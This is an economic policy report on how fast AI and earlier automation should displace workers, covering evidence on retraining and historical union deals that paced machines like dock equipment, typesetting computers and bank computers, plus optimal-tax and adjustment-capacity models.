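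Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than they would have without the programme. Most of the gain came early, and by the tenth year their annual pay was no higher than it would have been otherwise. Their new skills may have lost value, or workers outside the programme may have caught up. Hyman attributes the lasting part of the gain to training rather than to the longer unemployment benefits. In the regions that had lost the most jobs, approved workers were also more likely to change industry and move to places with better prospects.

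A randomised trial of other federal programmes was less encouraging. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) assigned job-seekers in 28 areas to three groups. One could use only basic services, another could also see a counsellor, and a third could get money for training as well. Counselling raised earnings over the next 30 months, but the training money had no measurable further effect. But many people without the money found a course elsewhere, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Thirty months is also a short time to judge a course that may take up the first year.

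Results are better when employers are involved from the start. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomised trials of programmes that screen applicants and train them for industries with good jobs to fill. Earnings rose by 12 to 34%. These programmes have some of the advantages of a transfer, because the training leads towards jobs that exist. But most participants had been in low-paid work, and a former miner has a much higher wage to recover.

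### Age, distance and local vacancies

Retraining pays off for the worker if the extra earnings exceed the cost:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{g}{(1+r)^t} > F + C$$

Here $g$ is the yearly gain in pay, $T$ the number of years it lasts, $r$ the discount rate, $F$ the pay given up while studying and $C$ any tuition the worker pays. Suppose a voucher covers the tuition, the worker gives up C$50,000 in pay to study for a year, and the new job pays C$6,000 a year more than the worker could otherwise earn. At a discount rate of 5%, the gain is worth about C$92,000 to a 35-year-old with 30 working years left and C$46,000 to a 55-year-old with ten. The younger worker would therefore gain from the course, but the older one would lose money.

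This gap between younger and older workers' gains depends on the pay rise lasting. If the rise fades within ten years, as it did in Hyman's study, a 55-year-old gains about as much as a 35-year-old. Age would still matter in hiring. Mid-career workers in Alberta thought employers preferred younger applicants, while workers in their twenties and thirties often moved into other industries.

Retraining courses also do not create jobs. The four Alberta workers who were still unemployed blamed the lack of jobs in small towns. Oxford Economics Australia expects the Latrobe Valley to have enough jobs overall for the roughly 300 fossil-fuel workers who will need new ones by 2035, but it forecasts weaker growth in industrial work than in other fields. Nearly three-quarters of the 300 are in specialist roles. A turbine fitter may therefore find no suitable job nearby, even if local hospitals need nurses.

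Many workers don't want to move away for a new job. Yallourn's staff told its owner that they wished to stay in the valley, and the coal workers in Alberta felt much the same. This makes the timing of local vacancies important. If a new plant opens two years after the old one closes, many of the workers it could have hired will have retired, left or taken casual jobs.

### Retraining workers exposed to AI

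*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines whether retraining helps people whose old jobs consisted largely of tasks AI could do. Customer-service agents, cashiers and office clerks are common examples. The data cover about 108,000 periods of federally funded training in the United States between 2012 and 2023. Hyman and colleagues matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only help with job-hunting. Both had worked in the same broad occupation, with similar exposure to AI, and had left their programmes in the same year.

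Over the nine months after training, workers from AI-exposed jobs earned about $1,470 more a quarter than their counterparts, or roughly 14%. People from less exposed jobs gained somewhat more. Exposed workers who trained for another exposed occupation gained only about $1,040, which is 29% less than exposed workers overall. On these figures, a customer-service agent would do better to train as a nursing assistant than to move into another kind of office work.

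Most of the gains came from the last few years of the data, when employers were short of staff, so they may not hold up if AI reduces hiring. Caseworkers also helped decide who could train, and they may have favoured people they expected to do well. Nine months is too short to show whether the benefit fades, as it did for workers displaced by trade. One of the researchers warned in an interview with Harvard Gazette (2025) against applying the results beyond lower-income displaced workers, a group that excludes many of the lawyers, analysts and programmers whose work AI can now do.

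In a revised version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues find that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and partly to new courses in skills that complement AI.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about the same federal programmes. It analyses more than 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 and finds that participants rarely moved into work that was harder to automate, and many returned to their old field. Where pay rose, some of the increase may have been a natural recovery from an unusually bad period just before they joined.

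The two studies measure different things. Hyman and colleagues count about 1.7 million periods of job training from 2012 to 2023, so most of the 23 million records probably belong to people who had only help with their job search. The DeepMind paper also measures how routine a job is, partly because exposure to AI doesn't show whether AI helps a worker or replaces them. It notes that AI had little or no effect on jobs before 2023. Hyman and colleagues' matched comparison is the better guide to what training adds to pay, but neither study tests how well retraining works once employers are replacing large numbers of people with AI.

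Many workers exposed to AI may not need much help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores 300 occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 34.7 million people in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million are in occupations that score above the median. Another 3.3 million, about 2.5% of the workforce studied, are both highly exposed and badly placed to change jobs. A government with a limited training budget could start with them.

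### When the neighbours buy the same software

Hazelwood's workers could transfer because three nearby stations still needed people who could run a coal plant. Unlike them, clerical workers can often work for a distant employer without moving. But if every insurer starts using AI to settle claims, claims handlers may not find an insurer anywhere that still needs them.

The speed of adoption makes a large difference to whether displaced workers can find similar jobs. Suppose a city has ten call centres with 200 agents each, and 30% of agents leave every year. If one centre replaces all its agents with software, those agents can apply for about 540 openings a year at the other nine, and nobody has to retire early to make room. If all ten centres halve their staff in the same year, they cut 1,000 jobs, but only about 600 agents leave voluntarily. The other 400 lose their jobs and can't move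 to another centre because none is hiring.

A deployment schedule could preserve some of those openings by staggering when employers or industries automate. A bank that had to wait until 2031 could hire agents from a retailer that automated in 2029. But the bank might need them for only two years, so it might prefer temporary contracts or leave the posts empty. A grant like Victoria's A$75,000 could persuade some employers to hire anyway, but it would only briefly delay a 30-year-old agent's need to find other work.

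Younger workers will more often need a different occupation, and the sectoral programmes suggest finding an employer before the course begins. A hospital group could interview former call-centre agents, agree to hire those who qualify as medical assistants, and help design the training. The government would have to support the trainees while they studied, which Alberta's voucher did not do. If the hospital group also planned to automate part of a medical assistant's work, the agents would need to know before they enrolled.

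## Earlier agreements that paced labour-saving machines

Employers and unions bargained over how quickly to introduce new machines long before anyone proposed a schedule for AI. Their agreements resemble an AI schedule more closely than a coal phase-out does, because the employers wanted the machines and the workers wanted time. Most of the agreements allowed the machines and settled how many people would stay on the payroll, for how long and at whose expense.

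| Agreement | Limit on the machine | Term | Who paid | Present workers | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US West Coast docks, 1960 | Union gave up most existing limits | To July 1966 | Employers, $5 million a year | Guaranteed weekly pay, better pensions | No guarantee |
| US railway firemen, 1963 | 10% of firemen's posts had to stay | Two years, but the rules outlasted it | Railroads | Job for life after ten years' service | Few openings |
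| New York newspapers, 1974 | None | Eleven years | Two newspapers | Jobs for life for about 1,800 printers | Trade closed to them |
| Indian banks, 1983 and 1987 | Caps on the number, power and location of computers | To 1989 | Banks | No dismissals | No promise |
| US East and Gulf Coast ports, 2025 | No full automation; one worker per yard crane | To September 2030 | Port employers | 62% pay rise over six years | Ports must hire when they add technology |

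### Paying for the right to mechanise

Before 1960, dockworkers on the US West Coast had rules on how much cargo a sling could carry and how many men each gang needed. Employers sometimes had to pay them to handle the same goods more than once. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) removed most of these rules and let employers change their methods, bring in labour-saving equipment and stop hiring men they did not need. The association represented shipping and cargo-handling companies along the whole coast, and a single union, the ILWU, represented the dockworkers.

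In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund paid for earlier retirement and other benefits. It also guaranteed each man a minimum number of paid hours a week if new methods, rather than a slump in trade, left him short of work. If the money ran out, benefits would shrink in proportion, so the workers carried the risk that machines would spread faster than expected. A strike that broke the agreement could cost the fund up to $13,650 a day, about one day's contribution.

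Some protection against overwork remained. A gang that moved cargo by hand still got two extra men for unloading and four for loading. But if the two sides could not agree on the crew size for a new method, the employer could set it until an arbitrator decided.

The guarantee covered only "present fully registered" men, "minus attrition", so the employers' obligation shrank as these men left. It did not cover others who worked on the docks. Cargo grew during the 1960s, and the registered men never needed the guaranteed pay. Containers then created a problem the agreement had not solved, because employers could have lower-paid workers pack them in inland warehouses. In 1971 the union demanded more control over container work and a full week's pay for every member, and its strike lasted more than four months in all.

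The ILWU never recovered the control it had sold. A later contract gave union members jobs until retirement, while employers could install new technology and leave retiring clerks' posts empty, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions*. S&P Global reports that in the union's most recent negotiations, in 2023, it had little success offsetting the automation rights it had already conceded.

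New York's printers held out for longer. In *Working-Class New York*, Freeman (2000) writes that their union had a virtual veto over automation at the city's newspapers. After a 114-day strike in 1962–63, the publishers accepted strict limits on using punched tape to set type, promised not to lay anyone off because of it, and agreed to share the savings. When the New York Post later tried to install a typesetting computer, the union asked for half the saving in wages. According to Time's *Unions*, the paper was short of money and gave up the computer.

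By 1974 the printers' position was much weaker. During a slowdown that year, managers at the Daily News brought out the paper without them. The union then signed an eleven-year contract with the News and the Times that gave the publishers an unlimited right to automate and to shrink the workforce through attrition. About 1,800 printers, including regular substitutes, each got a job for life and six months' paid leave. Those who agreed to retire also got $2,500.

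The Times set its last issue in hot metal in July 1978, four years after the deal. Freeman writes that the composing rooms soon became "ghost towns". The men with guarantees kept their incomes, but nobody replaced them, and their national union survived only by merging with a larger one. The papers could now publish during a strike, which helped the News and the Post to attack their remaining unions two decades later. Lifetime guarantees can also outlast the machine they were meant to deal with. After the Detroit newspaper strike of the 1990s, publishers were still offering about 90 printers $70,000 each to give up their guarantees, according to the printers' union, the CWA.

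In 1964 the longshoremen's union on New York's docks agreed to reduce the size of work gangs in phases, and employers drew on the savings to guarantee regular dockworkers 1,600 hours' pay a year, whether or not there was work. A charge on each ton of cargo funded the guarantee, so the money available rose with the traffic that containers made possible. The port had over 35,000 registered dockworkers in 1954. By 1989 it had about 8,000, who moved 50% more goods, though part of the fall in numbers came from a separate effort to remove casual workers.

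### Requiring a worker beside the machine

Firemen tended the fire on steam locomotives. Diesels have no fire, but in 1937 the firemen's union and nearly all American railroads agreed to keep a fireman on practically every diesel. The railroads still switched to diesels, which pulled almost every train by the late 1950s, but the agreement preserved the fireman's job for another 26 years at the railroads' expense.

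The railroads tolerated this until the late 1950s, when they argued that competition from other transport had made it too costly. In 1959 they proposed to remove firemen from freight trains and rail yards. A presidential commission considered firemen unnecessary on all but passenger trains and suggested removing most of the posts through attrition, The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported. The unions rejected its findings, and further talks failed. With a national strike close, Congress passed a law in August 1963 that sent the dispute to binding arbitration, which it had never done before, according to Presidential Emergency Board 177, which dealt with a later stage of the dispute.

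The arbitrators let the railroads abolish 90% of the firemen's posts but made the terms depend on seniority.

| Service as a fireman | Entitlement |
|---|---|
| More than ten years | A job for life, or until retirement or resignation |
| Two to ten years | A comparable job |
| Less than two years | Severance pay, up to six months' wages in some cases |

The D.C. Circuit's *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (1967) records that the railroads cut 18,000 firemen's jobs and paid about $36 million in separation benefits, an average of $2,000 per job, and that only 1,200 firemen moved into comparable jobs. Firemen had traditionally become engineers, so the cuts also removed the usual route into that better job.

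The award was meant to last for two years while the two sides negotiated something permanent. Instead, each waited for it to expire. The union expected the old rules to return in 1966, forcing the railroads to take firemen back, while the railroads expected the new rules to stay. The court sided with the railroads, holding that under railway labour law existing rules stay in force until someone changes them by the proper procedure. A temporary AI schedule could cause the same stalemate if nobody knew what would happen when it ended.

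East and Gulf Coast dockworkers won a similar requirement after a three-day strike over pay and automation in October 2024. FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* reports that the contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports and runs until 30 September 2030. Top hourly pay rises from $39 to $63. According to an unnamed source quoted by Fortune (2025), ports have more freedom to modernise, but they cannot fully automate and must hire workers when they add technology.

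The staffing rule requires at least one union member for each of the large gantry cranes that stack containers, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. The worker may operate the crane remotely but must oversee the whole movement. AI and other automation may not do any clerical work. The union can demand an audit of new technology, and an employer that breaks the contract may have to pay $10,000 a day. A full year of these payments would total $3.65 million, roughly the basic wages of 29 full-time workers at the 2030 rate, so a terminal that could replace many more workers might still gain from breaking the rule.

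Under the contract described in Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, an employer that wants new technology must first reach agreement with the union or go to arbitration. This gives the union a much stronger position than the West Coast union accepted in 1960, when an employer could make a change before arguing about it with the union. Jobs can still be lost, however. The previous contract also required agreement on staffing before a port could introduce semi-automated equipment, yet employers kept expanding its use, notably at a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey.

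The contract has almost four years to run, and there seem to be no figures comparing jobs lost to new equipment with the hiring it requires. For now, the contract's clearest effect is to keep fully automated terminals like the one in Long Beach, California, off the East and Gulf coasts. If cranes become able to work safely without supervision, their operators will be in the same position as the firemen in the 1950s.

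### Counting the computers in Indian banks

Indian bank unions came closest to a deployment schedule in the strict sense, because they limited how many machines the banks could install and where. In September 1983 the Indian Banks' Association, which represented 58 banks, signed an agreement with three unions. Each bank could have at most one large computer per centre, no more powerful than those at the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. Rural branches with 15 or fewer clerks could use accounting machines only for limited purposes. Banks could not dismiss anyone because of a computer and had to find displaced staff other work in the same town.

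The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Computerisation in Banks* (1989) describes a second agreement, from March 1987, in more detail.

| Subject | Limit for branch machines in the 1987 agreement |
|---|---|
| Number | Up to 3,500 by September 1987 and up to 5,700 in the next two years |
| Memory | 256 kilobytes |
| Use | One function per machine, such as savings accounts or payroll |
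| Workload | 2,200 savings accounts, or about 400 vouchers a day for most other accounts |
| Place | None in rural or semi-urban branches |
| Branch size | At least 1,000 vouchers a day in large banks, 750 in small ones |

A cap on the number of machines would have had little effect by itself, since one fast machine can do the work of several slow ones. The limits on memory and workload prevented that substitution, at least until the next agreement. Operators also got an extra 350 rupees a month, which gave some clerks a reason to want the machines.

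The caps were well below what the authorities had wanted. A 1984 plan called for 30,000 machines in 8,500 branches by the end of 1989. Even added together, the two quotas in the 1987 agreement come to 9,200. The unions caused some of the delay, but banks also had trouble finding suitable software, trained staff, space and a reliable electricity supply, so they might have missed the target anyway.

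India's finance minister, Madhu Dandavate, repeated in parliament that computers would not lead to dismissals (Parliament of India, 1990). Another member immediately asked about new recruitment, which the promise did not cover.

Employers could also get rid of people without dismissing them. At the Bombay operation of Banque Nationale de Paris, 37 employees left under a voluntary retirement scheme, and the bank recruited ten young women to work on computers at the customer counter. United Nations University's *Women's employment in banking* quotes a 39-year-old woman who says managers gave her little work for two years, refused to train her on the computers and then forced her to take the scheme. A colleague said the recruits started on about half the pay of the people who left. Another foreign bank, Grindlays, retrained its staff instead.

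The larger threat came from new competitors. In the mid-1990s the government licensed private banks that used computers from the start and were not bound by the old unions' agreements. Clerks at the state-owned banks still had secure jobs, but their employers were now losing customers because of slower service.

### Telephone operators, one city at a time

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, replaced its operators without any agreement on the pace. Operators connected calls by plugging cords into a switchboard, while automatic switching let callers dial the number themselves. AT&T's engineers began recommending automatic switching for large cities in 1917, but managers at its regional companies decided when each exchange would change over. About 32% of the company's telephones had dial service in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and the last exchanges changed over in 1978. Feigenbaum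 and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, argue that the change was slow because operators' work was tied to nearly everything else AT&T did and because automatic equipment at first paid for itself only in large markets.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the uneven timing to measure what happened to the women. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, waited until 1939. They concentrated on places with up to 100,000 people, where the whole town usually changed over at once, and dated the changeovers from company records and local newspapers. Many women changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees compiled by genealogists to follow about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared each operator with working women of similar age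 and background in the same neighbourhood:

$$Y_{i,t+10} = \beta_1\,(O_i \times C_c) + \beta_2\,O_i + \delta_{ct} + X_i\varphi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $Y$ is an outcome for woman $i$ ten years later, such as whether she has a job. $O_i$ marks operators, and $C_c$ marks cities that changed over during the decade. $\delta_{ct}$ accounts for whatever affected all women in a city, $X_i$ accounts for personal characteristics, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the unexplained remainder. Operators differed from their neighbours even in cities that did not change over, and $\beta_2$ measures that difference. The effect of automation is $\beta_1$, the additional difference in cities that changed over.

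| Ten years later | Effect of the changeover on operators |
|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | 8 percentage points less likely |
| Still an operator, if 26 or older at the start | 12 to 14 points less likely |
| In any job, if 26 or older at the start | About 7 points less likely |
| In another telephone-industry job | 1 point more likely |
| In a lower-paid occupation, if working | About 10 points more likely |

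The effects are averages over a group in which most women would have left the job within ten years anyway. The loss was much larger for those who had hoped to make a career of it. A government survey in 1933 found that of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 were working in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

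Younger women who came after them did much better. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80% as soon as a city changed over, which removed about 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women. Yet the share of young women with jobs did not fall in later years. More of them became secretaries or typists, and others took lower-paid restaurant work. There is no sign that wages dropped, although wage records are limited. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross take as evidence that employers found new uses for the available workers. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had reduced demand.

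AT&T converted the country slowly, but individual operators still had little time. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover itself took minutes, and most of the local jobs then disappeared. With staff turnover of up to 40% a year, the company could have eliminated many of those jobs by not replacing people who left, but that would have done little for the older women who meant to stay. The gradual spread may have done more for young women entering the workforce, since other employers in each city had to absorb only those from that city. The study cannot test this, because AT&T never switched the whole country at once.

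The telephone case therefore reverses the usual result of the union agreements, which protected current workers but left newcomers without a way into the trade. New York's construction electricians helped both groups. In 1962, during a city-wide union campaign about automation, they struck for a basic 20-hour week and settled for 25 hours. To help pay for the shorter week, the union let contractors use more apprentices, who earned less. It took on 1,020 apprentices that year, including more than 200 Black and Puerto Rican recruits, in a trade that had largely excluded both groups. But the electricians could be this generous because they had plenty of work and no machine was replacing them.

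### When a workforce can bargain over a machine

In the successful cases, one employer or association usually covered the whole trade, so no company lost business to a rival that hadn't signed. New York's elevator operators worked for many building owners, with no single employer or association to bargain with, and passengers could press the buttons themselves. The operators' union had brought the city to a halt with a strike at the end of the Second World War, but between 1950 and 1970 their number fell from over 24,000 to 11,000. The union won severance pay, pensions and some retraining, but no say over how fast the owners replaced them.

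Workers also needed to be able to stop production, which gets harder as the machine improves. Dockworkers in 1960 could still close every port on the coast. The New York printers were the exception among these cases, because they got their lifetime guarantee after the Daily News had already published without them. Perhaps the publishers accepted the guarantee because it ended the work rules at once and its cost would fall each year as printers retired.

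The machine also has to save enough money to pay for the deal. Containers saved so much labour that employers could guarantee dockworkers' pay and still save money. The New York Post could not find the money to share with its workers, so neither the paper nor the workers benefited from its computer.

Outside competition seems to have determined how long the agreements lasted. Railroads could afford unneeded firemen until other kinds of transport strained their finances, and Indian banks could tolerate slow branches until private banks opened. Concessions did not always save the employer. In 1966 the printers accepted 400 job cuts at the World Journal Tribune, a merger of three struggling New York papers, in return for eight weeks' severance pay, as Time reported. The paper closed the year after the printers made that deal.

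Workers in all these cases were strong enough to leave a record, so the cases make bargaining look more effective than it usually is. A port is also hard to bypass, which gives its employers less reason to resist and its union more power, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed to the agreements.

### Which AI-exposed workers are in this position

Port clerks on the East and Gulf coasts are the clearest example, because they already have a ban on AI doing their work until 2030. Their employers bargain through one alliance and cannot move the harbours. Shippers could send some cargo through other coasts, but this is slow and expensive for goods bound for New York or Atlanta.

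Government clerks are the next best placed to win such an agreement, because a tax office or benefits agency has no competitor and a sizeable minority of American public employees belong to unions. In 1961, New York's transit authority wanted to test a subway train without a crew. The union threatened a strike and won a two-year guarantee against layoffs, with a driver on board during the trial. The savings disappointed the authority, which eventually abandoned the train. But federal employees, and state and local employees in most states, cannot legally strike, so many clerks would have to put pressure on politicians, who may want the savings.

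Film and television writers have a strong union that bargains with an association of studios, and they have already won limits on AI. But they are vulnerable to competition, because viewers can watch videos made by people who never signed the studios' contract. Bank and insurance staff in countries with industry-wide bargaining, such as Sweden, are in a similar position. They can negotiate with all the established employers at once, but not with a new online firm that starts with hardly any clerks.

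Most call-centre agents, bookkeepers, programmers and freelance translators meet none of the conditions. Few American workers in these occupations belong to a union, their employers do not bargain together, and clients can send the work to another company or country. An AI system can also take over their calls or accounts during a strike, much as managers at the Daily News took over the printers' work in 1974. To give these workers any say over the pace of AI, a law would have to bind all their employers at once, including those that serve the same customers from abroad.

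## Economic models of how fast automation should go

Dockworkers, printers and bank clerks bargained for as much time as they could get and did not have to work out the best pace for the whole economy. Over the past decade, several economists have tried to do so, counting both the savings from the machines and the workers' losses.

A technology that eventually makes a country richer can still be adopted too quickly. An insurer deciding when to replace its claims handlers with software compares the software's price with the wages it would save. It has no reason to count what the handlers lose while they look for work, or how much harder they make the search for other job seekers. Ignoring these losses would have little effect on the timing if displaced workers could move straight into equally good jobs, or borrow cheaply until they found one. Economists who recommend slower automation therefore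 have to explain why workers can't do either.

### Workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2025) argues that firms automate too fast because displaced workers can borrow only a limited amount. When firms automate an occupation, pay in it falls. Its workers gradually recover part of the loss by moving to other occupations, where automation has raised pay. They would like to borrow against those higher future earnings in the meantime, but few banks lend to people who have just lost income.

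Firms plan their investments using the market interest rate, which reflects the choices of people who can afford to wait. Displaced workers are less patient because they are short of money now. The value today of a dollar that arrives in year $t$ is

$$\omega_t = e^{-\rho t}\,\frac{u'(c_t)}{u'(c_0)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future, $c_t$ is what a person spends in year $t$, and $u'(c)$ is the value of one more dollar to someone who spends $c$. This value is higher for people who spend less.

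Suppose $\rho$ is 4% and $u'(c)$ is $1/c$, as in Beraja and Zorzi's simulations. A worker in an unaffected job spends $50,000 a year throughout, so a dollar in five years is worth 82 cents to her today. A displaced worker spends $30,000 now and expects to spend $40,000 in five years, so the same dollar is worth only 61 cents to him. If automation costs him 70 cents now and gives him a dollar in five years, it looks worthwhile at the market interest rate but leaves him worse off. Slower automation lets him keep more of his income in the years when he needs it most.

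Beraja and Zorzi find that a tax on automation raises total welfare even when they weight people's interests so that the government gains nothing from redistribution itself. They fit their model to the American economy from 1980, when routine jobs, the kind that firms could later automate, made up 56% of employment. Automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level without a tax, and 22 years under the best policy. The tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to between 6.5 and 7% over a decade, and is close to zero by year 25, when most of the workers who will move have done so.

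| Group | Effect of the tax, as an equivalent change in consumption |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Workers in other occupations | −0.19% |
| Later generations | −0.08% |
| Overall | +0.20% |

The overall gain is about 0.2% of spending, or $100 a year for someone who spends $50,000. Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper estimated it at 4%, twenty times as much, and recommended at least halving the speed of automation. The revised version still supports some slowdown, but such a large change is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

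The gain from slowing automation could be larger or smaller for AI. Beraja and Zorzi found larger benefits when the pay gap between automated and other occupations opened faster than it did after 1980, and AI may spread faster than earlier automation. But they also note that AI that works with language tends to affect skilled, better-paid people, who can borrow more easily. The argument for slowing down is therefore stronger for call-centre agents, who often need more help to get through a bad year than lawyers with savings do.

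### A tax that starts high and fades

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, recommend a similar tax, but their reason is to spread the loss more evenly. They assume that firms choose the pace that maximises total output, so their case depends on the judgement that an extra dollar does more good for someone who has just lost income than for others.

In their model, a machine can do everything that a worker in a disrupted job does, so an employer will pay the worker no more than the machine costs:

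$$w_t = \frac{1+\tau_t}{A_t}$$

Here $w_t$ is the wage, $\tau_t$ is the tax rate on the technology, and $1/A_t$ is the pre-tax cost of a machine that replaces one worker. If that cost falls to $40,000 a year, so does the clerk's pay. A 10% tax would keep her pay at $44,000.

For a single technology, the best tax rate in each year is

$$\tau_t = \sum_x \frac{\ell_{x,t}\,w_{x,t}}{m_t}\left(\frac{\chi_{x,t}}{\bar\chi_t}-1\right)\left(-\frac{\partial \ln w_{x,t}}{\partial \ln k_t}\right)$$

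The sum runs over groups of workers, $x$. The first term is the group's total pay, $\ell w$, divided by spending on the technology, $m$. The second is how much more an extra dollar is worth to that group than to the average person. The third is how far the group's wages fall as employers use more of the technology, $k$.

Suppose workers in disrupted jobs earn twice as much in total as employers spend on the machines, and an extra dollar is worth 20% more to them than to the average person. If using 10% more machines cuts their wages by 2%, protecting these workers adds $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2$, or 8 percentage points, to the tax. Once half of them have left for other work, it adds only 4 points if nothing else changes. The tax eventually falls to zero because no one is left in the disrupted jobs for it to protect.

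Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to clerical, sales, production and transport jobs in the United States. People who held such jobs in 1985 had 16% slower income growth by 2007 than similar workers in other occupations. The model matches that figure when workers move out of disrupted jobs at a rate of only 2.7% a year. The recommended tax is roughly 7.5 to 10% from 1985 to 1995. It then declines, reaching 1% by 2020 in the scenario where it fades fastest. Without the tax, automation makes the disrupted workers 1 to 3% worse off and everyone else 8% better off. The tax improves the disrupted workers' position by 2 to 4 percentage points, enough to turn their loss into a small gain, and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points.

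If workers can save, the best policy looks much like a deployment schedule. It blocks the technology completely for about five years, so that workers can build up savings and start moving to other work, and then allows it gradually. Lehr and Restrepo compare this to announcing the technology in advance and promising to deploy it later.

The five-year wait loses little money in the model because the first machines cost barely less than the workers they replace. AI may not fit that assumption. If software costing $5,000 a year can replace a clerk who costs $45,000, a ban would deprive employers of $40,000 a year per clerk from its first day. A 10% tax would add only $500 a year to the software's price, so it would hardly delay anyone.

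The results also do not support slowing down research. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that if the technology had improved half as fast, welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even with no tax on automation. Under a tax, the employers with the most to gain still adopt the machines, and the government collects revenue that it can share out. Slower research keeps the better machines from everyone and raises no revenue. A schedule that bans all use until a fixed date falls between the two, since the technology keeps improving but even the most valuable uses have to wait.

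Other economists have studied the narrower question of whether to tax robots to reduce inequality. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) supports a tax that lasts until the affected workers retire, because in its model the economy adjusts as younger workers replace older ones. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) considers lasting differences in pay, which can justify a permanent tax. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) proposes starting an AI tax when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds that the best robot tax is zero in its main case, but it compares economies that have finished adjusting, so its result is consistent with a temporary tax during the transition.

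### When too many people need retraining at once

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) focuses on adjustment capacity, the number of displaced workers an economy can retrain and place in new jobs each year. Instructors, course places and careers advisers are limited, and governments cannot add them quickly. The model fixes how much work AI eventually takes over and varies only how fast this happens.

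Adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end:

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1-a_0}{a_0}\,e^{-\kappa t}}$$

Here $a(t)$ is the share of eventual adoption that has happened by year $t$, $a_0$ is the share at the start (10%), and $\kappa$ is the speed. If AI eventually takes over a share $\bar\imath$ of all work, employers displace $\bar\imath\,\kappa\,a(1-a)$ of the workforce each year. This reaches its maximum when adoption is half complete:

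$$\Phi_{\max} = \frac{\bar\imath\,\kappa}{4}$$

If adoption follows a logistic curve with growth rate $\kappa$, it takes $2\ln 9/\kappa$ years to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level. Levy Yeyati sets $\bar\imath$ at 35% and compares two adoption speeds, assuming that 2.6% of the workforce can be placed in jobs each year.

| | Slower path, κ = 0.30 | Faster path, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10 to 90% of adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
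| Peak displacement, share of workforce per year | 0.35 × 0.30 / 4 = 2.6% | 0.35 × 1 / 4 = 8.75% |
| Workforce displaced in that time | 28% | 28% |
| Most the economy could retrain and place in that time | 38% | 12% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force | 8% | 26% |

The slower path has room for everyone who loses a job, but on the faster path at least 16% of the workforce must still be waiting, or have given up, when adoption reaches 90%.

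The number of workers who find a new place each year, $M$, depends on how many are waiting, $U$, and on capacity, $Z$:

$$M = Z\left(1-e^{-\rho_0 U/Z}\right)$$

The constant $\rho_0$ is the rate at which people would finish if there were no queue. Levy Yeyati puts it at 1.26 a year, which means each person would take nine and a half months on average. If 1% of the workforce is waiting, about 1% of the workforce finds a place each year, and the average wait is a year. If 10% is waiting, only 2.6% of the workforce finds a place each year, and the average wait is almost four years.

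Some people leave the labour force instead, for disability benefits or early retirement. Many retrained workers also enter their new jobs at once, which lowers pay in those jobs and makes the wait less worthwhile. In a workforce of 170 million, about the size of the American one, the rise from 8% to 26% would increase the number of people leaving for good from 4 million to about 14 million.

Levy Yeyati's February 2026 version claimed that there is a single best speed and that the market always exceeds it. The November paper drops this claim and asks how much AI would have to raise productivity for the faster path to be worth its cost:

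$$g = \frac{(1-\xi)\,\Delta C_D + \Delta C_U}{\Delta B}$$

$\Delta C_D$ is the extra pay lost because more people leave the labour force, and $\Delta C_U$ is the extra pay lost while people wait and retrain. $\Delta B$ is the benefit of getting each unit of productivity growth sooner. $\xi$ is the value of free time to those who stop working, as a share of the pay they give up. If free time has no value ($\xi = 0$), people leaving the labour force account for 8.1 percentage points of the required gain and waiting accounts for 3.8, for a total of 12.0% after rounding. If free time is worth 58% of lost pay ($\xi = 0.58$), the contribution from people leaving falls to 3.4 points and the total falls to 7.2%.

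Productivity reaches the same level on both paths, but the gains come about six years earlier on average on the faster one. AI must eventually raise output per worker by 7.2% from its starting level for those earlier gains to outweigh the harm.

Levy Yeyati also estimates what one more displaced worker costs the economy on the slower path, in years of average pay.

| Who bears the cost | At the peak | Five years later |
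|---|---|---|
| The displaced worker | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| Other people in the queue | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Total | 2.51 | 1.22 |

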